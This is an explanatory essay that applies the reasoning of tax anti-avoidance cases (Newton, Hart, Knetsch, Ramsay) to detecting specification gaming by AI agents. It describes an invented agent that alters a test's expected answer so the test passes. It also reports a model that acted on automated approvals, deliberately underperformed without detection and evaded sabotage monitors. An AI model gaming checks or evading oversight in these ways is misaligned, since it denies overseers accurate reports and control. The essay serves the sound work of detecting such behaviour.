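# Inferring purpose from artificiality, circularity and lack of commercial substance: tax avoidance cases and the detection of specification gaming by AI agents

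## What is being inferred, and from what evidence

Tax avoidance is the use of lawful transactions to pay less tax than would otherwise be due. Most countries have rules, in statutes or court decisions, that deny a tax saving even to a taxpayer who has met every literal condition for it. Applying these anti-avoidance rules usually means deciding what the transactions were for. Taxpayers seldom volunteer that they acted to save tax, so courts look at what they did: whether money came back to its source, whether each step achieved anything, whether the parties fixed the sequence in advance, and how the tax saved compares with any profit the transactions could make.

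Evaluators of AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using other software. Agents sometimes earn a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure, and an evaluator who suspects this may have little evidence except the log of the agent's actions.

### What an anti-avoidance rule does

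*Abus de Droit and the General Anti-Avoidance Rule of Income Tax Law* (Prebble, Baranger and colleagues, 2008) places tax avoidance between evasion and mitigation. Evasion means lying about income, as when a cash business understates its takings. Mitigation means saving tax in a way that the statute plainly encourages, such as deducting a gift to charity. Avoidance means truthfully reporting transactions that were contrived to reduce tax.

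Their example is a British land sale. Bowater, a paper company, wanted to sell land to Milton Pipes for more than £250,000. A tax on development gains applied where the development value in a sale exceeded £50,000. Bowater first sold the land in five undivided shares, at £36,000 each, to five companies in its own group. Each of the five then sold its share to Milton Pipes for £50,000, making a profit of £14,000, well under the threshold. The ten transactions amounted economically to one sale, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated them as separate sales, and Bowater escaped the tax.

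A general anti-avoidance rule lets courts reach the other result. According to Arnold (2019), in *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries*, a United Nations guide for tax officials, such a rule typically applies when three conditions hold. The arrangement must produce a tax benefit; obtaining that benefit must be its sole or main purpose, or one of its main purposes; and the arrangement must frustrate the underlying aim of the provisions the taxpayer used. "Arrangement" here means all the steps, agreements and payments that a court considers together, whether or not they are enforceable.

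The second condition is needed because tax results alone don't distinguish abuse from ordinary commerce. A company that borrows to build a factory and a company that borrows to create a deduction both end up with a smaller tax bill, and Arnold thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to tell them apart on that basis. Taxpayers also have no duty to maximize their tax bills. A well-paid professional who gives up work for subsistence farming does not go on paying tax on the lost salary. Tax law relies on purpose in more routine rules too. Many countries let a business deduct expenses incurred *for the purpose of* earning income, since a test that required actual income would deny the deduction to ventures that failed. The IMF's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016) describes the limit of legitimate planning as a matter of degree.

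### Motive and purpose

Tax courts often use "purpose" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it means whatever a person had in mind. The Privy Council's decision in *Newton v Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1958), an Australian appeal, illustrates the difference.

Three private companies in the motor trade had made large profits, and their wealthy shareholders would have paid tax at 75% on any dividend. In December 1949, one of the companies attached a special dividend of nearly £460,000 to 80,000 of its shares. The shareholders sold those shares for about the same sum to Pactolus, a share-dealing company that could pay for them only out of the dividend it was about to receive. The shareholders then spent £400,000 of the price on new shares in the motor company and kept £60,000 in cash. The parties banked all the cheques simultaneously. On paper, the shareholders had received the price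 of their shares rather than a dividend.

Nobody disputed that the transactions were genuine. The statute applied to any arrangement with "the purpose or effect" of avoiding tax, and Lord Denning, giving the court's judgment, read purpose as "not motive, but the effect which it is sought to achieve". The test was whether an observer could tell from the overt acts that the parties had carried out the arrangement in that particular way so as to avoid tax. If ordinary business or family dealing could explain the acts, the section did not apply. So it does not catch a man who sells shares just before a dividend, even if he privately meant to escape the tax, because nothing in the sale shows that. It did catch the motor company shareholders, although their companies badly needed the new capital that the arrangement supplied, because the acts showed that avoiding tax was one of its ends, which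 was sufficient. The Privy Council's *Ashton and Another v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (1975), a New Zealand case about income diverted to family trusts, also treats the end achieved as decisive and the taxpayer's motive as irrelevant.

The narrower meaning is practical because taxpayers will invariably claim non-tax reasons when it helps them, as Arnold observes, so their word can be relevant but should not settle the question. Not every legal system goes as far as *Newton*. German law requires an actual intention to reduce tax, but Prebble and colleagues report that the courts presume this intention once the objective elements are present. In one German case, a man let his flat to a colleague and rented two rooms in the colleague's matching flat on the same estate, while both men lived elsewhere. The leases turned the costs of the flats into deductible expenses. The court inferred the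 intention to reduce tax by asking whether anyone who simply wanted a home, or rental income, would have arranged things that way.

Purpose cannot be completely separated from motive. To judge whether ordinary business explains an arrangement, a court has to know something about what the business wanted, so some evidence of motive is still relevant. But the narrower sense of purpose, meaning the aim that best explains why something was done the way it was, is the useful one for comparing taxpayers with machines. With that definition, one can ask about the purpose of a program's conduct without first deciding whether the program has a mind.

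### An invented tax arrangement

Suppose a country taxes company profits at 25% and lets a company deduct whatever it pays for research in the year it pays. Alder, a furniture maker, has a profit of 1,000,000 and expects a tax bill of 250,000. On the last day of its tax year it signs a bundle of documents that an adviser has prepared, and within an hour four things happen:

1. Birch, a finance company, lends Alder 1,000,000.
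2. Alder pays the 1,000,000 to Cedar, a tax-exempt research body that Birch controls, for research on a subject of Cedar's choosing.
3. Cedar, which has guaranteed Alder's loan, pays the 1,000,000 to Birch. This clears the loan, and Cedar waives any claim against Alder.
4. Alder pays Birch a fee of 50,000.

Alder claims a deduction of 1,000,000, which reduces its taxable profit to zero. If we ignore how the fee is taxed, the parties finish the day as follows.

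| Party | Paid out | Received | Change before tax | Change after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 | −50,000 | +200,000 |
| Birch | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | +50,000 | +50,000 |
| Cedar | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −250,000 |

An indicator is an outward feature of conduct that a court treats as evidence of purpose (some statutes list such features). Four are visible here. The 1,000,000 moves in a **circular flow** that starts and ends with Birch and leaves everyone's position almost unchanged. Cedar has no money left for research. The payment through Cedar is an **inserted step**, which changes the tax result but not the commercial result. Without it, Birch would have made a loan and Alder would have repaid it within the hour, with no deduction for anyone. The documents set up a **pre-arranged sequence**, because once Birch has lent the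 money the remaining payments are practically certain to follow, and Alder never risks owing 1,000,000 that it cannot repay. The **advantage is disproportionate**, because the arrangement saves 250,000 in tax, costs 50,000 and has no prospect of any profit apart from tax. Lawyers would say that the arrangement lacks commercial substance, meaning a real change in risk, profit or economic position apart from the tax result.

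Honest businesses sometimes produce each of these features. Borrowers repay early, and lawyers script the closing of a merger down to the minute. The combination counts against Alder because only the deduction explains it. Without the deduction, Alder would have been paying 50,000 just to move money in a circle, and it presumably would not have taken part. (What an actor would have done without the advantage is the counterfactual.) Alder's finance director may sincerely have wanted to support research, but that motive does not explain why Cedar had to hand the money to Birch.

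### Specification gaming

An AI agent works towards a goal that somebody has written down, such as a score, a set of tests or a reward signal in training. The written goal is never quite everything its author wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases from machine-learning research, gives the example of a household robot whose designers want it to tidy the house but reward it for reducing visible clutter. The robot could earn its reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means scoring well on a task as written in a way its designer did not intend.

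A plainer case is a coding task involving a small program that calculates parking charges. The tariff is 4 an hour, so a three-hour stay should cost 12, but a fault in the program makes the answer 9. An automatic test runs the program on a three-hour stay and checks whether the answer is 12. A developer asks an agent to repair the program, and the agent's score depends on whether the test passes. The agent changes the 12 in the test to a 9. The test now passes and the agent gets a perfect score, but the program still undercharges.

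The agent's passing test corresponds to Alder's deduction. The condition for the deduction was written to stand for research that a company has paid for, and the test was written to stand for a program that works. Both Alder and the agent met the condition without supplying what it stood for.

### The action record and the reasoning trace

An agent's action record holds its tool calls, commands and edits, with their results. For the parking task it would contain five entries:

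1. Ran the test. Failed: expected 12, got 9.
2. Opened the program file.
3. Opened the test file.
4. Replaced 12 with 9 in the test file.
5. Ran the test. Passed.

Many models also write text while they work out what to do. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is not part of the action record, and it could matter a good deal for the parking task. In one possible trace, the model writes that the fault is hard to find and that changing the expected figure will make the test pass. In another, it writes that the program multiplies hours by 3, so the tariff must be 3 an hour and whoever wrote the test made a mistake. Both traces lead to the same five entries, but the first is gaming and the second is an honest, if careless, mistake.

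If the record also showed that the agent had opened the tariff, with its charge of 4 an hour, just before editing the test, the innocent explanation would be much harder to sustain. The evaluator would have reached that conclusion by asking, as in *Newton*, whether ordinary conduct could account for the acts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports test results for the company's flagship model, includes work by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission before acting outside its task, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these runs, Astra had correctly identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. This suggests that it had not mistaken them for consent, which would have been a plausible explanation from its actions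 alone.

### Why the reasoning may be missing or unreliable

A model's provider can withhold the trace or release only a summary of it. Professional testers face these limits too. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of them. It could not read the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested with figures for an older model, GPT-5.5.

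The trace may not disclose what drove the action. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a method for detecting when a model games a task without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) addresses the same problem. A monitor is a program or model that reads an agent's record and scores how likely it is to contain gaming. If it reads only text, it has little to catch when the reasoning looks plausible but the model is exploiting a loophole. The paper's method instead examines the model's internal computations, and it detected reward hacking over 25% better, in relative terms, than strong alternatives, including a monitor that reads the chain of thought. That is encouraging for developers, but outside evaluators will often have no access to a model's internals.

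The newest evidence is OpenAI's report on its own model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor can be expected to detect less of its misbehaviour. Astra was better able to control what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

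OpenAI says that the findings on evasion rest largely on tests that instructed the model to evade, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Neither qualification makes the trace much more reliable for an evaluator, since a model that misbehaves less often can still leave less evidence when it does. The system card also reports that, with its reasoning switched off, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models could. OpenAI has no plans to offer that mode, but it notes that when a model needs no written reasoning, monitors can in effect check only its actions.

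The design of future models may have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a kind of network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without producing text. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque to humans. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

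An evaluator who has no reasoning trace, or has reason to doubt the one she has, is in roughly the same position as the judges in *Newton*, who had to decide what purpose explained a series of overt acts. OpenAI expects monitors that read only actions to flag many highly destructive ones, but it is far less hopeful about subtle misconduct such as deliberate underperformance, which can look just like a lack of ability. An altered parking test falls somewhere in between. Can an evaluator infer purpose from features of the action record, such as a loop that leads nowhere or an edit that improves only the score, as a court does from features of an arrangement?

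## How a court moves from outward facts to a purpose

English judges were inferring intent from outward facts long before there was an income tax. A statute of 1571 made a transfer of property void against creditors if the owner had made it to defraud them. Debtors rarely admit that aim, so courts looked for signs of it. The leading authority is Twyne's Case, which lawyers cite as a decision of 1601, although the hearing recorded in the surviving Star Chamber notes took place on 28 April 1602.

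Pierce owed £1,100 to Twyne and money to others. He secretly signed a deed giving all his goods to Twyne, but he kept the deed and went on using the goods, selling them and marking the sheep. The deed became known only when an under-sheriff arrived to seize property for another creditor. A crowd of up to a hundred people then resisted him in both men's names. The Star Chamber, a royal court, fined Pierce and Twyne £200 each for the riot and the fraud together.

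The judges found "all the badges of fraude" in the deed, and Hawarde's *Les reportes del cases in Camera Stellata, 1593 to 1609* lists seven. The gift covered everything Pierce owned, down to the shirt on his back. The deed carried a false early date, and it was a deed poll, which one party executes alone. Pierce kept the deed, he continued to use and sell the goods, and no outsider knew of the gift until the sheriff came. The seventh badge was the intent to defraud other creditors, which is the conclusion the other six were supposed to support.

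Honest people sign deeds poll and keep documents at home, but they don't usually sell goods they have already given away. Pierce did owe Twyne money, so he had an ordinary reason to transfer something to him, but the debt did not explain the false date or the secrecy.

Twyne's Case is weaker support for inferring purpose from outward facts alone than its reputation suggests, because the judges also had direct evidence. The scrivener who drew up the deed testified that the parties meant to defraud the other creditors, and Twyne more or less confessed. Later courts still inferred fraud from outward signs, and they added to the list of signs. The Maryland State Archives' *13 Eliz. Cap. 5, Fraudulent Conveyances*, a commentary on the 1571 statute, lists among them unusual clauses, an "artful and forced" appearance, and a transfer made while a lawsuit against the donor was pending.

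### From *Newton* to a statutory list

Under the general test for tax cases in *Newton*, a court asks whether the overt acts show that the parties proceeded "in that particular way" to avoid tax. Lord Denning said that nobody who sees a father declare a trust for his wife and daughter, or a private company turn itself into a public one, can tell that the purpose was to avoid tax. Either act may save tax, but people do both for other reasons. In three earlier Australian cases, by contrast, the parties had exchanged cheques for matching amounts, and the Privy Council had no doubt that they did it that way to avoid tax.

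The motor companies' arrangement looked similar but was larger. The three companies together paid £1,764,136 in special dividends. Their shareholders received £1,661,772 for their shares and put £1,185,631 of it back into the companies. Pactolus, the intermediary share dealer, collected a dividend of about £460,000 from one company and then resold that company's shares for £80,000. It could set its £380,000 loss on the shares against the dividend, so it owed tax on only £80,000.

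The words "in that particular way" make the test workable. The companies' need for capital explains why the shareholders reinvested, but not why they sold shares to Pactolus, since they could have taken the dividend, paid the tax and reinvested what was left.

The test leaves the judge to decide which facts matter and what counts as ordinary dealing. Australia replaced the section applied in *Newton* with Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, which covers schemes entered into after 27 May 1981. The government's explanatory memorandum described the new position as akin to the one in *Newton*, but saving tax now had to be the dominant purpose of someone who took part in the arrangement, rather than one purpose among several. Section 177D also listed eight matters from which a court had to draw its conclusion about purpose.

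### The split loan in *Hart*

The best-known application of the list is the High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v Hart* (2004). In 1996, Mr and Mrs Hart decided to buy a new house and let their old one. Australian law allows landlords to deduct interest on a loan for a rental property, but not on a loan for their own home. The Harts borrowed $298,000 for 25 years through a mortgage broker, Austral. They used $95,112 to refinance the old house and spent most of the remaining $202,888 on the new one.

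Austral called the product a "Wealth Optimiser". The borrower made one monthly payment, as on any mortgage, but could divide the debt into two accounts and choose which one the payment reduced. The Harts directed every payment to the home account. Interest on the investment account went unpaid, so the lender added it to the debt and charged interest on the total.

The first month shows how this worked. The starting interest rate was 9.15% and the payment was $2,533. If we simplify by charging interest monthly, it comes to about $1,547 on the home account and $725 on the investment account:

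| | Home account | Investment account | Total debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening debt | 202,888 | 95,112 | 298,000 |
| Interest added | +1,547 | +725 | +2,272 |
| Payment | −2,533 | 0 | −2,533 |
| Closing debt | 201,902 | 95,837 | 297,739 |

An ordinary loan with the same payment would also have left a total debt of $297,739, but both parts would have fallen. Under the split loan, the home debt fell faster while the investment debt, which carried the deductible interest, grew. The Harts paid the lender the same total amount but could deduct more of it. Austral gave them an illustration with $145,023 borrowed for the home and $120,592 for the investment property. In that illustration, the investment debt nearly doubled in eight years, and the extra deductions over 25 years came to $169,470.

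The sums in dispute were small. The tax commissioner disallowed deductions of $96 and $365 for each of the Harts in the first two tax years. He allowed the interest they could have deducted on an ordinary loan and disallowed only the excess.

### The eight matters applied

The table sets out the matters in section 177D, as it stood at the time, with the facts that the judges considered under each. ("Scheme" is the Australian statute's word for an arrangement.)

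| Matter | Facts in *Hart* |
|---|---|
| Manner in which the scheme was entered into or carried out | Austral promoted the split loan by comparing it with ordinary loans; the Harts directed all payments to the home account |
| Form and substance | One advance, repayable in 300 instalments, treated as two loans |
| Timing and duration | A 25-year loan; the home would stay mortgaged to secure the investment debt long after the home debt was gone |
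| Tax result | Larger interest deductions |
| Change in the taxpayer's financial position | The Harts were better off, but only through the tax saving |
| Change in the position of connected persons | No gain or loss for the lender or its agent from the split |
| Other consequences | Interest compounded on the investment account |
| Nature of the connections | The loan contract, and the Harts' marriage |

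All five judges found for the commissioner. The manner of the scheme carried the most weight, because only tax explained the terms of the loan. The court could take the comparison it needed from Austral's own brochures, which described how much sooner the home loan would be paid off, and how much larger the deductions would be, for the same monthly payment. Justices Gummow and Hayne found that the other seven matters either supported the same conclusion or were neutral. Only Justice Callinan drew a conclusion from the scheme's duration. The home would have to stay mortgaged after the Harts had paid off the home debt, because the growing investment debt might come to exceed the value of the rental house. On form and substance, he suggested that the Harts might have negotiated a loan that did not put both houses at risk if they defaulted, and he treated their failure to consider this as some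 indication of purpose.

The judges disagreed slightly on whether one matter can decide a case. Justices Gummow and Hayne held that a court must consider all eight matters and cannot treat the manner of the scheme as conclusive. Justice Callinan thought that one matter could be strong enough to reveal a dominant purpose. These positions are compatible if a court must consider all eight but may then find that one outweighs the rest.

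In *Federal Commissioner of Taxation v Hart*, the Harts' private motives were irrelevant, and the statute did not permit the court to hear Mr Hart about them. He told a newspaper that the tax saving "wasn't even a bit of a reason" and complained that he had never had the chance to explain his motives (Zeman, 2007).

### The purpose of what?

Two years earlier, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Hart v Commissioner of Taxation* (2002), three appeal judges had considered the same eight matters and reached the opposite result. They did not dispute the main facts. Justice Hill even accepted that only tax could explain how the parties had formulated the scheme. But he treated the whole borrowing as the scheme, and the dominant purpose of the borrowing was to pay for two houses.

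The High Court of Australia held that people can pursue a sensible commercial end and still choose the means for the dominant purpose of saving tax. The Harts would have borrowed anyway, so the question was why they borrowed in this form.

Justice Hely, one of the three appeal judges, observed that the more narrowly a scheme is defined, the more likely a court is to find that its purpose was tax. Almost any honest transaction has some clause that is there only for tax reasons, and a determined official could isolate that clause and call it a scheme. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice McHugh replied that the definition must include whatever produces the tax benefit. Here that meant the borrowing itself, because without a loan there is no interest to deduct. They added that a business that leases its premises rather than buying them, partly because rent is deductible, still has the dominant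 purpose of getting premises, so its choice should survive.

Justices Gummow and Hayne answered that their conclusion depended on how else the Harts could have borrowed, so it held for both the wide scheme and the narrow one. Their answer is convincing on these facts because Austral had documented the alternative in detail, but it would be less convincing if nobody knew what the ordinary version of the transaction looked like.

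An evaluator of an AI agent faces the same choice. Suppose an agent spends two hundred steps trying to repair a program and then alters the test. The purpose of the whole run was probably to repair the program, so an evaluator who looked only at the whole run would clear the agent, even though it altered the test in order to pass it. *Hart* suggests asking about the purpose of the part of the conduct that produced the advantage, while still interpreting that part in the context of the whole task.

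### Which indicators recur

Most of the eight Australian matters only name a topic for the court to consider, such as timing, without indicating what would be suspicious. Several later lists are more specific. The European Commission's 2012 recommendation on aggressive tax planning, which does not bind member states, describes six situations that suggest an arrangement is artificial. South Africa's section 80C dates from 2006, and India followed it closely in section 97 of its Income-tax Act 1961, which it has since replaced. Canada added its own list to section 245 of its Income Tax Act in 2024.

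| Indicator | EU 2012 | South Africa s 80C | India s 97 | Canada s 245 | Australia s 177D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money travels in a circle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Elements offset or cancel each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Little change in risk, profit or cash flow apart from tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Change in financial position |
| Form of the steps differs from the substance of the whole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Form and substance |
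| A party takes part mainly to make the tax result possible | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Tax benefit is large beside the expected profit | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Manner is unusual for business | Yes | Elsewhere in the Act | Elsewhere in the Act | Not named | Manner |
| Timing | Not named | Not named | Relevant, but insufficient alone | Timing between steps | Timing and duration |

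All four of the newer lists include circular flows, cancelling elements and the absence of real economic change. That agreement is some evidence that these features indicate purpose, but the legislatures did not choose them independently. South Africa and India use nearly the same wording, and drafters read one another's statutes.

Courts use these lists to answer different questions. In Australia, a court uses the eight matters to reach a conclusion about purpose. South African law treats purpose and commercial substance as separate requirements. Kujinga explains in *The Economic Substance Doctrine Against Abusive Tax Shelters in the United States* that purpose alone cannot identify the arrangements the law should strike down, because people nearly always avoid tax on purpose, even when they do so permissibly. In Canada, a significant lack of economic substance tends to indicate that the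 taxpayer has misused the legislation, and a court considers separately whether saving tax was one of the main purposes.

The lists also differ in legal force. Under the Indian section, round-trip financing is enough to establish that an arrangement lacks commercial substance. In South Africa it is only indicative, so a court must still decide how much it proves. Writing in 2015, Kujinga found no South African decision interpreting commercial substance, and pointed out that the statute gives no method for comparing the tax benefit with the effect on risk or cash flow.

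### Who has to prove what

In most of these systems the taxpayer bears much of the burden of proof about purpose. An Australian taxpayer who appeals against an assessment must prove that it is excessive. That rule matters most when evidence is missing. The Harts' lawyers argued that the couple had done little more than borrow more heavily against the rental house than against their home, which investors commonly do. The trial judge found no evidence that any lender would have offered the Harts a separate 25-year interest-only loan. The comparison therefore remained the ordinary loan, with interest and principal paid on both parts.

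South African law presumes that the sole or main purpose of an avoidance arrangement was to obtain a tax benefit, unless the taxpayer proves otherwise. Indian law goes further and presumes that a tax benefit was the main purpose of the whole arrangement if it was the main purpose of even one step, again unless the taxpayer proves otherwise. In the United States, according to Kujinga's description of the leading Supreme Court case, the taxpayer has to prove that the transaction meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax.

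German law formally places the burden on the other side, but it presumes intention, so the court has to establish only three objective elements. According to Prebble and colleagues, these are that an objective outsider with the same economic aim would have chosen a different arrangement, that the chosen arrangement reduced tax, and that no other important reason justifies it.

Under the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co v Canada* (2005), taxpayers have to refute the existence of a tax benefit and of an avoidance purpose, while the government has to establish abuse. This division makes some sense, since the taxpayer knows best why it acted and the government is better placed to explain what the statute was for.

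An AI agent cannot produce board minutes or call a witness, so a presumption of guilt would be very hard for it to rebut. In practice, evaluators decide who bears the burden of proof when they set how strong the evidence must be before marking a run as gaming.

### The inference as odds

The cases have a common logic that probability theory can state compactly. A feature of an arrangement is evidence of a tax purpose only to the extent that tax-driven arrangements show it more often than ordinary ones. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

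likelihood ratio = probability of the feature if tax explains the form ÷ probability of the feature if ordinary business explains it

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then has a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds in favour of a tax explanation before considering the feature, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. Courts do not calculate this way, and nobody has reliable figures for most tax arrangements. The formula is still useful because it separates how suspicious a feature is from how common abuse is, which are easy to confuse.

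In an invented example, a tax office reviews 1,000 arrangements. Tax explains the form of 200 of them and ordinary business explains the form of the other 800, so the prior odds of a tax explanation are 1 to 4. Money flows in a circle, returning to its source, in 120 of the tax-driven arrangements (60%) and 24 of the ordinary ones (3%). The likelihood ratio is therefore 60 ÷ 3 = 20. For an arrangement with a circular flow, the posterior odds of a tax explanation are ¼ × 20 = 5, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 120 of the 144 arrangements with a circular flow are tax-driven.

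The results in the decided cases depend largely on the lower half of the ratio. In Lord Denning's example, a father who sets up a family trust may well be saving tax, but fathers with other aims do the same, so the two probabilities are similar and the ratio is near 1. The trust therefore hardly changes the odds. A ratio can also be below 1. If the Harts had shown that borrowers with no rental property often split their loans in the same way, that would have counted in their favour.

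Prior odds matter just as much. If only 1 arrangement in 100 were tax-driven, the same circular flow would give odds of 1/99 × 20, or roughly 1 to 5, and about five out of six accusations would be wrong. Judges see cases that a tax authority has already picked out as odd. If an evaluator screens every run of an agent that seldom games its tasks, a much larger share of the resulting accusations will be wrong, even with an equally good indicator.

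### Counting one fact twice

The likelihood ratios of two features can be multiplied if the features are independent within each group, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Features of the same arrangement are often not independent.

Suppose the tax office also records whether each taxpayer's cash position, apart from tax, ended up almost unchanged. This is true of 140 of the 200 tax-driven arrangements (70%) and 56 of the 800 ordinary ones (7%), a ratio of 10. Money that travels in a complete circle necessarily leaves the cash position almost unchanged, so all 144 arrangements with a circular flow have this second feature too. It therefore adds no evidence once the circular flow is known, and the odds that such an arrangement is tax-driven remain 120 to 24, or 5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 10 would wrongly give 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. Someone who did this would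 expect to be wrong once in 51 cases, when the true figure is once in six.

The correct method is to ask how much the second feature adds once the first is known:

combined ratio = ratio for the first feature × ratio for the second among cases that already have the first

In the example the second ratio is 1, because every arrangement with a circular flow has the unchanged cash position, whatever its purpose.

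Statutory lists make this mistake easy, because several entries can describe one fact. Alder, the furniture maker that borrowed 1,000,000 and paid it to a research body controlled by the lender, would match most rows in the comparison above. The money went in a circle, the payments cancelled out, the cash flows apart from tax barely changed, and Cedar was there to make the deduction possible. These four facts largely describe the same loop. Two of the badges in Twyne's Case overlap similarly, since a man who wants a deed kept secret will naturally keep it himself.

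In *Hart*, the larger deduction appeared under form and substance, the tax result and the Harts' financial position. Justices Gummow and Hayne acknowledged that the tax results improved the couple's finances, and they did not claim to have several separate proofs. The interest rate is a better candidate for additional evidence. It was slightly higher than on Austral's standard loans, and a borrower who gained nothing from splitting the loan would have had no reason to pay the difference.

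Dependence can also make the evidence stronger than the separate ratios suggest, when two features that are each common in honest business are rare together. For example, many people borrow more heavily against a rental property than against their home, and many loans allow unpaid interest to be added to the debt. Far fewer people have one mortgage on which every payment reduces the home debt while the rental debt grows for years.

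An evaluator could make the same mistake with the agent that changed a parking test from 12 to 9. A checklist might record that the agent edited the expected answer, that the test went from failing to passing, and that the program still returns the wrong charge. Once the agent has put the program's wrong answer into the test, the other two entries follow whether it was gaming the test or had honestly misread the tariff, so they deserve no extra weight. An entry showing that the agent had opened the tariff before the edit would be new evidence, because it does not follow from the edit.

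## Circular flows of money and repeating loops of action

Courts were refusing tax relief for circular payments well before legislatures listed circular flows as an indicator of tax avoidance. A few of the judgments give the sums in enough detail to trace the money from start to finish.

### Knetsch's annuity bonds

On 11 December 1953, Karl Knetsch, aged 60, bought ten annuity bonds from the Sam Houston Life Insurance Company for $4,004,000, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Knetsch v. United States* (1960). He paid $4,000 by cheque and borrowed the other $4,000,000 from the insurer. The bonds would grow in value for 30 years and then pay him a monthly income. If he defaulted on the loan, the insurer could take the bonds but could not pursue him for the rest of the debt.

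Knetsch owed 3.5% interest, payable a year in advance, while the bonds grew at 2.5%. On $4,000,000, he would lose $40,000 a year before tax. But the contract let him borrow against the coming year's growth immediately. Five days after paying the first $140,000 of interest, he borrowed back $99,000 of the $100,000 the bonds were due to gain that year, and paid $3,465 in interest on the new loan. He did much the same in 1954.

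| | 1953 | 1954 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash towards the bonds | $4,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Interest paid, and claimed as a deduction | $143,465 | $147,105 | $290,570 |
| Lent back by the insurer | $99,000 | $104,000 | $203,000 |
| Net cost to Knetsch | $48,465 | $43,105 | $91,570 |

The deductions would have saved Knetsch and his wife $233,297.68 in tax over the two years, leaving them about $141,700 better off after the net cost.

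On paper, the bonds would also pay him $90,171 a month from the age of 90. But his yearly borrowing kept their value only $1,000 above his debt. If he had continued borrowing until then, they would have paid him $43 a month. He stopped in December 1956, when he surrendered bonds worth $4,308,000 to cancel a debt of $4,307,000 and received the remaining $1,000.

The court concluded that the $203,000 of "loans" was a rebate of interest, and that the insurer had kept the $91,570 as its fee. It disallowed the deductions because there was no real debt to pay interest on. Knetsch argued that the bonds' net value would have exceeded everything he had paid if he had held them for ten years. The court replied that this assumed he would pay off the original $4,000,000 in cash, which it considered wholly unlikely.

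Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas accepted that Knetsch was bound to lose money apart from tax, but pointed out that so is someone who has savings in a bank at 3% and borrows from the same bank at a higher rate. This is a good reason not to treat every circular transaction that loses money as a sham. However, the borrower in his example still has her savings, while Knetsch's bonds were never worth over $1,000 more than he had borrowed against them.

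### Loans that cancelled out in *Ramsay*

The House of Lords (1981) considered a more elaborate circle in *W. T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners*. Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and wanted a loss to set against it. It bought a ready-made scheme from specialists, which ran as follows:

1. Ramsay paid £185,034 for shares in a company called Caithmead. On 23 February 1973, it also made Caithmead two loans of £218,750 each, both at 11% interest.
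2. A week later, it used a right in the loan terms to cut the interest on the first loan to zero and raise the interest on the second to 22%.
3. On the same day, it sold the second loan, which was now much more valuable, for £391,481. This produced a gain of £172,731.
4. On 9 March, Caithmead went into liquidation and had to repay the first loan. Its shares had lost nearly all their value, and Ramsay sold them for £9,387, a loss of £175,647.

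Ramsay hoped that the gain would be exempt, as a gain on a simple debt, and that the loss would be deductible. The two almost cancelled, differing by £2,916, and Ramsay also paid fees. A finance house provided all the money for the loans, on terms that ensured it would get the money back.

Lord Wilberforce called the loss a mirror image of the gain, since neither could have occurred without the other. He thought it wrong to look only at the step that produced the loss, and held that the scheme as a whole had produced neither a gain nor a loss. In *Furniss v Dawson*, the House of Lords later extended this approach to arrangements that do not cancel out.

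In *Ramsay*, nobody had to infer the purpose, because the consultants' letter described a "pure tax avoidance scheme" and the company admitted that it was one. In *Knetsch*, the trial judge had found that the deduction was the taxpayer's only motive, but the Supreme Court decided the case without relying on that finding. Both courts used the circular flow of money to decide whether a loss or a debt existed, and inferring a purpose from that flow takes a further argument.

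### From a circle to a purpose

That argument works by elimination, as it did for Alder, the furniture maker. When each party's payments and receipts cancel out, the payments have not changed who owns an asset, who bears a risk or how much cash anyone has to spend. The tax result is the only remaining explanation for paying a promoter to arrange the payments.

Courts can treat a flow of money as circular even when it does not cancel out exactly. Knetsch was left with $1,000, and a court that required an exact match would have allowed his deductions. Promoters can also deliberately leave a chance that the transactions will not cancel out. Taxation (2004), a British professional magazine, reported a House of Lords case, *Scottish Provident*, about two offsetting options on a government bond. The taxpayers argued that there was a small but real chance that the options would not be exercised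 together. The Lords found that the parties had chosen the option price to create that chance, without commercial justification, and treated the options as one transaction that produced no real loss.

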